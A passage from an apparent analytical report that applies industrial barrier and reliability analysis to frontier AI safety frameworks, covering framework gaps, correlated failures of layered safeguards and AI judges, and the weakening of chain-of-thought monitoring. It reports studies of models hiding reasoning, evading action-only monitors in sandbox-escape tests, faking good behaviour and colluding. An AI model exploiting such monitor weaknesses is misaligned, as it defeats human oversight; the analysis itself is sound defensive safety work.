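Manipulation is the only pathway that one of the three frameworks leaves out entirely. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, arguing that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, objects that even with advance warning, society could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI had defined in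 the framework's first version. OpenAI includes manipulation again in its governance framework, but calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI does investigate and disrupt influence operations, so it has a barrier after the top event. Google DeepMind was the only company in SaferAI's study to cover all four risk domains SaferAI suggested, including manipulation.

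Another auditor could reasonably change several of these marks. They might count OpenAI's ban on releasing a model without sufficient safeguards as a barrier, or decide that its response teams don't count without a time limit. Two auditors would need written rules for such cases before anyone could compare their results.

### When an empty cell is a real gap

An empty cell shows only that a document does not mention a safeguard, and the company may still have one. The contents of Anthropic's August Risk Report list monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions by internal models. Including these in the audit above would probably raise Anthropic's mark for preventing internal sabotage to "specified barrier". OpenAI's mark would probably rise too, because it now runs classifiers on its most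 capable internal models.

Companies also do things that their frameworks do not strictly require. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic states in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has not promised to, so the framework allowed for a pause but gave an auditor no reason to count on one. The pause keeps new models from the public, but it would not by itself stop a spy, or a misaligned model already at work inside the company.

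OpenAI's framework requires staff to compile a Safeguards Report, which is close to a barrier audit, before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. The report identifies the ways severe harm could happen in that deployment, matches each one to its safeguards, describes how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. It lists nearly everything a bow-tie diagram would show. OpenAI publishes information about the safeguards but may summarise or redact it. An auditor with inside access should ask for this report first, then check whether any cell that looks empty from outside is also empty in the report.

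An auditor who has only the published text can conclude at most that it describes no barrier for a pathway. That finding is still worth reporting, because a regulator who holds a company to its own framework cannot easily enforce a safeguard that the framework leaves out, and the company can drop such a safeguard more easily. To conclude that the pathway has no barrier, the auditor needs internal records and answers from staff.

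An auditor can prove that there is a gap by finding one unprotected pathway, but no amount of access would let them prove that every pathway has a barrier. That would require a complete list of pathways, and nobody can show that a list is complete. Even if every cell in the table above contained a tested barrier, the companies could still be open to disaster through a fifth pathway.

The criteria for choosing which risks to track can also leave pathways out. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria. The criteria keep the list manageable, but they could also exclude a gradual loss of control that nobody yet knows how to measure. Cohere's framework leaves out risks from autonomous models partly because research on them is immature. That may be true, but a threat can be real before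 anyone has studied it well.

Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a claim about completeness in its argument about misalignment, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". This step gets about two pages, compared with twelve for the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Two pages may be enough, but outsiders would find this step the hardest to check, because they would have to think of a threat that Anthropic had not.

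### How much do hazard searches miss?

Engineers have the same problem with chemical plants and cars. They can't calculate the share of hazards a team found without knowing how many there were. They can wait for accidents and check whether the team predicted them, or give the same system to another team and compare the lists. Waiting for accidents works poorly for catastrophes because they are rare and everyone is trying to prevent them. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an STPA team found a hazard that a HAZOP team had missed. That comparison combined the two approaches, but it tested both teams against only one fire.

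Comparisons of methods give mixed results. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) found that the two methods gave similar results for a system that helps cars avoid collisions. In FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. Systems theorists criticise this focus on broken parts, which gave reason to expect FMEA to do much worse than STPA. The comparison was not a blind trial, because the STPA results came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, and one driver-assistance system cannot settle the matter for AI companies. Still, the finding suggests that the choice of method may matter less than advocates of particular methods claim.

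Teams can also disagree about which hazards matter. In the European project ASSURANCE, which Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues described in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Teams that ranked scenarios by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that did not use probabilities. The teams that used probabilities mostly agreed on the ranking, even though their frequency estimates for the same scenario differed widely. AI auditors will probably disagree at least as much, since ammonia storage is a familiar technology with decades of accident records.

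Comparing published catalogues of AI risk gives a rough idea of how much any one list omits. The MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery et al., 2024) combined 43 earlier classifications and sorted their 777 risks into 23 groups. On average, the earlier classifications mentioned only 34% of the groups, and even the broadest mentioned about 70%. Many were never meant to cover everything, so the share they left out is not a failure rate. But an auditor who started from one published list would probably miss whole kinds of risk.

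A catalogue entry is also much less specific than a pathway. "Cyberattack" might cover a criminal using a public product, a spy with stolen weights, and an unsupervised model in a company's test environment, each of which needs different barriers. Meta's framework, which includes specific threat scenarios, scored highest of the twelve for risk modelling at 41%, followed by xAI's at 31%. None of the companies published estimates of how likely or severe their scenarios were, so an auditor could not tell from the frameworks which scenarios to check first.

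Such detail would have mattered before the Hugging Face break-in. SaferAI was right that loss of control was a weak area across the industry, but OpenAI could not have used a low score in a broad area to identify which of its models was running without monitoring.

### Testing the auditors

Planting gaps for auditors to find is a direct way to measure what they miss. An independent panel could alter a copy of a company's internal documents, for example by deleting a safeguard from one pathway or removing the name of the person responsible for another. The real safeguards would stay in place, and the auditors would know that the panel had planted gaps but not where or how many.

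Suppose the panel plants 20 gaps and the auditors find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find seven real gaps that the panel did not know about. If real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, the company has about

7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

real gaps, of which the auditors missed three. With only 20 planted gaps, this estimate is rough. The auditors' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which puts the number of real gaps between about 8 and 15. The estimate could also be too low, because the panel can only plant gaps of a kind it has thought of.

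Using two teams avoids that particular problem. Both would audit the same company with the same documents, without contact, and then compare their lists. If their searches are independent, the total number of gaps is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number that both found. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and they have ten in common, the estimate is 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100, and the 32 gaps they found between them would be less than a third of the total.

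A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams think differently. If the company has 50 gaps, but 20 are of a kind that neither team's training covers, the teams could still find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with ten in common, and estimate a total of 30. That result would look just as good as before, but the estimate would leave out 20 gaps. The teams should therefore come from different backgrounds, for example barrier analysts and systems theorists, or security specialists and people who study misalignment.

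Anthropic has already run a similar comparison on a smaller problem. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The company compared the system's results with those of outside researchers in paid bug bounties between April and September 2026, and announced in October that it had met its goal of finding at least as many jailbreaks as they did. Counting the jailbreaks that both searches found would give a rough estimate of how many both missed.

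These tests would show how much comfort to take from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has one serious gap. If tests show that the auditors find 80% of such gaps, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17,

or about one in six. If they find only half, the chance is still one in three. Nobody has published such a success rate for audits of AI safety frameworks, so a clean audit of one is currently hard to interpret. An audit that does find a gap is useful without one, because the company can check the finding for itself.

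## Do safeguards fail together?

Several barriers can fail together from one shared cause, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. At the petrol depot, for example, the alarm and the screen shared a gauge. If an auditor counts three good barriers on a pathway, they may protect little better than one because of such a shared cause.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. It splits each barrier's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every barrier in the group at once, and the rest happen separately. If each of n barriers has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

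P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose each barrier fails with probability p = 0.1 and a tenth of those failures are shared by all the barriers (β = 0.1). Two barriers then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, and three with probability 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107.

| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
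| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

If the barriers fail independently, adding a third makes the pathway ten times safer. If some failures are shared, the third barrier removes only about 40% of the remaining risk and a fourth removes almost none, because adding barriers cannot bring the total below βp, which is 0.01 here. The developer would do about as well as adding a third barrier by keeping two and reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, which brings the total to 0.0108.

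Under the model, an auditor who sees one barrier fail should also trust the other less. If the two barriers were independent, the second would still have a 10% chance of failing. In the example above, the chance rises to 0.0181 ÷ 0.1, or 18%. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components that could fail from the same cause, for example because they share a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. When one component turns out to be deficient, the NRC adjusts the probability that the same problem has affected the others in its group. Someone auditing AI safeguards could likewise group two filters from the same team, and trust the second less after finding a flaw in the first.

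### Separating the barriers

The usual remedy is to find what the barriers share and change it. If the depot has two float switches, the same sticky residue could jam both, so the depot could replace one with a pressure sensor, which works on a different physical principle. It could give each device its own power supply and data connection, so one power cut or broken cable does not disable both. It could also have separate teams install and maintain them, since a technician who misreads the manual will probably make the same mistake on both devices.

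The ATLAS particle detector at CERN has separate systems for routine control and protection. The protection system has its own redundancy and can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls (Sakharov, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, 2026), so a fault in those controls need not disable it.

AI developers can do some of this too. A filter that matches fixed patterns works differently from a language model that evaluates each request, and an identity check doesn't use the content of the request at all. But engineers can only separate causes of failure they have noticed, and using separate teams is less effective than it sounds.

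### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The method works best if programs that people write independently also fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later developed STPA.)

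Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test inputs. Individually, the programs were extremely reliable. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the faults that caused them. They concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of the shared failures.

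Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only whether the versions fail independently. Three programs that sometimes fail together can still be safer than one, but the experiment shows that nobody should calculate the benefit by multiplying the programs' individual failure probabilities.

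People who never spoke to each other can make matching mistakes simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half the inputs are easy, and each program fails on 2% of them, while the other half are hard, and each fails on 18%. Each program fails 10% of the time overall. Even if the programs fail independently on any given input, both fail with probability

0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0164

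instead of 0.01. The programs share no code, no author and no particular flaw. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that uneven difficulty is enough to make separately developed versions fail together.

Testing can reveal that safeguards' failures are linked, but it is much worse at proving that they are independent. Butler and Finelli made this point about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in ten billion runs, and no practical number of tests could confirm that rate.

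N-version programming used to be expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again. If the same model writes every version, the versions will have even more in common than the 27 student programs did.

### AI models make similar mistakes

Many AI safeguards are themselves AI models, so it matters whether different models miss the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They could not simply count how often two models agreed, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. They started from a measure that corrects for this:

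κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If they are independent, they will agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were.

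One study sorted AI models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

In a second experiment, nine AI models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. A company that uses one model to monitor a similar one should expect the monitor to be too lenient.

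Those models are now old, but a newer comparison also found shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. They measured each pair's similarity by how much space was saved by compressing the two models' answers together instead of separately, then checked how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on other tasks. On a scale where 0 means no more than chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. A developer can therefore roughly halve the overlap by choosing models carefully, but choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

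Insurers have an interest in correlated failures because one shared flaw could produce many claims at once. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, found substantial correlations between the errors of models with similar algorithms, the same training data or a common foundation model (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

### Measuring layers together

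Yang tested safeguards directly, rather than using benchmark questions as a stand-in. The safeguards were five checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command. Four were AI judges, and one was a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the text. Yang ran the checks on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
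|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives a β of about 0.46, far above the 0.1 in the earlier example. Yang also expresses the result as the number of independent layers each pair of safeguards is equivalent to. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, any two AI judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. For example, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.3 layers.

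This is good evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard, but it does not make the rules a strong barrier. They missed 53% of a set of actions they were not designed for, mostly involving cloud systems. Yang's main test detected no link between the rules and the judges, but this does not establish that they are independent. On a harder set of commands from another team, where every check missed most cases, the rule-judge pairs were about midway between independence and complete dependence.

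The two ways of counting differ over actions that a check refers to a person instead of blocking. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Switching those between caught and missed reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Barrier analysts require a barrier to detect, decide and act. If nobody is available to review the action, the judge has only detected the problem, so it isn't a complete barrier.

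Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a small language model, using 100 harmful requests and three separate runs. Without any safeguards, the results of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because the model complied with many of the same requests each time. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that baseline. The highest was only 0.03 above it, and the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.09.

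Much of the association in those correlations came from the difficulty of the requests. Without the baseline, a researcher might have attributed it to flaws that the safeguards share. Accounting for difficulty removed 71% of the association among the six weaker safeguards, but only 34% when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work with a second model. For Yang's AI judges, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how it was measured. Nobody can yet give a single figure for the effect of difficulty, and Goel and colleagues found that it mattered much less on ordinary questions.

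The source of the overlap affects the remedy, though not how often the barriers fail together. If two filters share a flaw, replacing one may help. If some requests are hard for any filter that reads them, another such filter will probably have trouble with the same ones. The developer then needs something like an identity check, which is no harder when a request is subtle.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards as a working stack. When they tested six of them one at a time, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they combined the six, the stack failed on 57%, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement. Safeguards in a real system run in sequence, and one that changes a request or an answer also changes what the next one checks. All seven together also refused 83% of harmless requests, although separate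 tests had suggested 60%. The models in this study are years behind current ones, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's products. But a developer who measures safeguards separately could still misjudge how they perform together on newer models.

### Training methods with common weaknesses

Some safeguards are much harder to test this way, because they might fail only in models more capable than any that exist. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore reasoned about how seven techniques for making AI systems safe could fail:

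- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, using written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker model supervises a stronger one.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty.
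- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then developers train a stronger system on the combined results.

They compared these with seven conditions that could defeat them.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
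| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
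| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models behave well in training but not elsewhere | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer gains less than it might expect from using all three. Debate and representation engineering share only the weakness in the last row. Dung and Mai see that combination as promising, but nobody knows whether the two work together in practice.

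The table records the judgment of two researchers, who call it exploratory. An entry means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques in the same row could have very different chances of failing. Their written reasoning is sometimes more pessimistic than the table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that Scientist AI could fail if a system's abilities are extreme.

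Most of these techniques only make attempts at harm rarer, so they are not barriers. If they fail, attempts become more frequent on every pathway that starts with a misaligned model. The monitor may also fail if the company trained it with the same methods.

### A simulation that assumed independence

A bow tie simulation posted as a preprint in June 2026 estimated the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its diagram has six threats on the left, such as a model that only pretends to share human goals, with two or three preventive barriers on each line. The calculation multiplies each threat's probability by its barriers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), as in layers of protection analysis, and adds the six results. The simulation repeated this 1,000 times, drawing every input at random from a range based on published expert opinion (*Monte Carlo simulation*).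 The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That is a surprisingly narrow range for an event with no precedent, and it depends on the barriers being independent. Take a pathway with a threat probability of 0.15 and three barriers, each with a PFD of 0.5. If the barriers are independent, the result is

0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.019.

If they always fail together, the extra two barriers add nothing, and the result is

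0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075,

which is four times as high. Doing the same for all six pathways, with the simulation's central values and only the best barrier on each, raises the total from about 12% to 38%. Complete dependence is an extreme assumption, but independence is extreme too, and most of the range between them lies outside the published interval.

The simulation also puts the same barrier on several pathways. "Scalable alignment techniques", for example, appear on three. Each run draws a separate failure probability for each appearance, so the techniques can work well against one threat and badly against another purely by chance. If they did not work at all, all three pathways would become more dangerous at once, and the total would rise from about 12% to almost 20%.

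Several barriers do not exist yet, including alignment techniques that work on systems far beyond human ability and a global protocol for shutting AI down in an emergency. An auditor would mark these as future plans. They greatly affect the result, because the six threat probabilities add up to 0.89 before the barriers reduce them about sevenfold.

The interval is narrow because the simulation varies the six pathways independently, so high values on some offset low values on others. With the ranges in the preprint, each pathway's result has a standard deviation of about 20% of its value, but the standard deviation of the total is only about 8% of its value. If all six rose and fell together, the interval would be roughly 9% to 17%. The preprint's sensitivity test gave a similar range, with a result of 8.2% when all six threat probabilities were set low and 17.9% when all were set high. Running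 the simulation a million times would not make the interval more reliable, because it reflects only the ranges chosen for the inputs and not whether the model is right.

The right-hand side has a separate problem. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, and treats this as a sign that mitigation would usually work. But its formula has already multiplied every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score would be about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that could overlap.

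The preprint lists independence as an assumption and warns that correlated failures could increase the risk. It also finds that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because many of the inputs came from similar estimates.

*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which is common in nuclear power, offers a more careful way to use numbers. It estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by modelling the chains of events that lead to them. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps, valves and cables and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI model cannot be divided this way and can discover new ways to fail. The paper's method therefore uses broad probability bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures. Assessors trace pathways from a model's abilities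 to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For the pathway with three barriers, an auditor could report a range of 2% to 8%, explaining that the lower figure assumes the barriers fail independently and the higher one assumes their failures are completely dependent.

### What an auditor can read, and what needs a test

An auditor can find some shared causes of failure in the documents by listing what each barrier depends on and looking for dependencies that appear more than once.

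| Shared cause | What the auditor can read | What needs a test or records |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Whether the filter, the monitor and the model they watch come from one model | How often they miss the same cases |
| Same monitor | Whether one monitoring system covers several pathways | How often it fails, and whether anyone notices |
| Same decision-maker | Whether one person or group can approve, delay or waive several safeguards | Whether pressure has affected those decisions |
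| Same capability assessment | Whether several safeguards start only when a model reaches a threshold | How often the assessment underestimates a model |

The last row applies to most frameworks, so one underestimate like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face break-in could leave several safeguards missing at once. Decision-makers are also easy to identify, since Anthropic and OpenAI each give the same few leaders final authority across their risk domains. Base models are harder to identify because a published framework may not specify which model runs a filter, so the auditor may have to ask.

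Safeguards with different names may still fail on the same cases, just as models from different companies make similar errors. To measure how often safeguards fail together, the developer has to run them on the same cases and keep the result for each case, not just each safeguard's average. It should also run the cases with no safeguards, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, and then test all the safeguards together.

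If two barriers never fail together in a test of 560 cases, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 cases without a joint failure. The cases must also resemble the real threat, and Yang's cases did not include anyone deliberately trying to defeat several barriers at once.

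A developer without such results can still use layers of protection analysis if the auditor gives related barriers less credit. Two AI judges that read the same text would count as one barrier, which is close to the 1.2 to 1.4 layers Yang measured. A fixed rule and an AI judge could count as two if tests on the relevant pathway show that both work there.

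## Do safeguards stay as strong as when they were assessed?

A barrier can pass an audit and stop working a month later without anyone noticing. The overflow switch at the petrol depot is almost never triggered, so a broken switch looks the same as a working one. Reliability engineers call this a *hidden failure*. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares it to a flat spare tyre, which the driver discovers only when another tyre bursts. The burst tyre is an *evident failure*, which the driver deals with straight away.

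### Finding failures before they matter

Several degradation factors could weaken the switch. Residue can jam the float, or an operator tired of false alarms can disconnect the switch. The pipeline company might also start pumping faster, and the valve would then close too late to prevent an overflow, even at its usual speed.

Each factor needs its own control. The depot could clean the float on a schedule, require a signature before anyone disconnects a safeguard, and review the barriers before agreeing to a faster flow. These controls can lapse too, usually without any immediate effect.

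A *proof test* checks for hidden failures by deliberately creating the condition that should trigger the safeguard. A technician lifts the float and checks whether the valve shuts. Checking only that the float moves would miss a stuck valve.

The time between tests affects how far anyone can rely on the barrier. If λ is the rate of undetected failures per year and T is the number of years between tests, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly

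PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

The barrier works right after a test. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily, reaching about λT (the failure rate times the time between tests) just before the next test, so the average chance is about λT/2. At 0.02 failures a year, the average is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.05 with tests every five years.

Once the auditor had struck out the barrier with the shared gauge, the better-equipped depot could expect one overflow in 10,000 years. That figure assumed a PFD of 0.01 for the automatic shut-off. If the depot saves money by testing the shut-off every five years, it should expect one overflow in 2,000 years, although the bow tie diagram would look the same.

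The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Suppose it finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until the depot replaces the equipment after 20 years. With yearly tests, the average PFD is then about

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.02 × 20 ÷ 2) = 0.029,

nearly three times the simple estimate. Most of it comes from the failures that the test cannot find, so testing more often would barely help.

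A test can even disable the barrier it checks. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. British investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck and that its overfill switch did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one.

### Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, had several barriers against a leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank. The reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tons of gas escaped over the city and killed thousands of people.

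| Barrier | What it was for | Its state that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold enough to slow a reaction | Off for months, to save money |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected, with a section of pipe missing |

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how the plant adapted to the loss of refrigeration. The operating manual required the liquid to stay below 5°C, with an alarm at 11°C. Without cooling, the tank was usually near 20°C, so managers raised the alarm setting to match, and staff stopped recording the temperature. An auditor reading the manual would have found a refrigeration system and an alarm, but in practice the plant had neither.

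Some of these decisions probably seemed reasonable. The plant had stopped making the chemical in October, and staff may have thought the scrubber was less urgent with nothing in production, but the tanks were still full. The scrubber and the flare were also too small for a release of this size, so they would have failed the test of effectiveness even in good repair.

Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, has long maintained that a worker let the water in deliberately, while others blame careless washing of nearby pipes. The barriers were in the same condition whichever account is true.

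### Norway's duty to know what is impaired

Norway's rules for offshore oil and gas address this kind of decay. Under section 5 of its Management Regulations, companies must set performance requirements for the equipment, people and procedures that make up each barrier, and keep the barriers working throughout the life of the platform. Staff must know which barriers exist, what each is for, and which are impaired or out of action. The company must repair those barriers or compensate for the loss. If a gas detector fails, for example, managers might forbid welding nearby until someone fixes it.

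The regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, also collects companies' test results every year and publishes failure rates for equipment such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves. A company can see whether its valves fail more often than other companies' do, and the regulator can see whether failures are becoming more common across the industry.

At Bhopal, a rule like this would have made the missing refrigeration a problem on the first day, before any leak. The rule would have worked only with honest reporting and a regulator able to stop the plant. Norway also has an advantage over AI regulators, because platforms use similar valves and can test them in similar ways.

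### Reasoning that monitors can read

AI safeguards lose strength mainly because the demand on them changes, as happened with the depot's valve when the petrol came in faster. They do not physically wear out, and a filter's code will be the same in five years.

The clearest example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which many developers rely on as a safeguard against misaligned models. Current models usually work through hard problems in written text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, reads this text and can block an action if the text reveals a harmful plan. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile.

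The monitor depends on two limitations of the models it checks: they need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they are bad at controlling what that reasoning shows. The second limitation still seemed secure in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control and called this reassuring.

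Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less reassuring. Jeffrey Wang and his colleagues found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

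The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sees the same trend in its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling their reasoning text when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor more often if it saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

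Neither team measured how often a monitor would miss a real attempt at sabotage. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can hide its reasoning may never do so. Still, the evidence for the direction of change is fairly strong, because a developer and a government institute agree on it, and the developer would have preferred the opposite result.

An example shows how a monitor could weaken without any change to it. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful plans when the reasoning is visible and 50% when it has only the actions to go on. If 95% of harmful plans need visible reasoning, the monitor misses

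0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12

of them. If a newer model needs visible reasoning for only 60%, the figure becomes

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The PFD has more than doubled. A developer that tested the monitor on saved transcripts from the older model would still get 0.12.

UK AISI thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. Developers could slow the loss of readable reasoning by avoiding designs that move reasoning out of the text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes disagreement among experts about whether such designs will become dominant and whether monitoring actions could be enough to prevent harm. It summarises a May 2026 report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, and counts more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It warns that some of this degradation could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely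 track the relevant properties.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also stop being useful while developers continue to run it. Suppose a developer treats a score below 60% on a biology test as evidence that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Once every new model scores 95%, the test can no longer provide that evidence, and the developer has to find a harder test or assume that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did something similar to assuming danger with Astra.

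A good result on a safeguard test can be misleading. If a developer trains its filter on a collection of known jailbreaks, the filter will soon block nearly all of them. Its score on that collection is then weak evidence of how well it will block new jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns more generally that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

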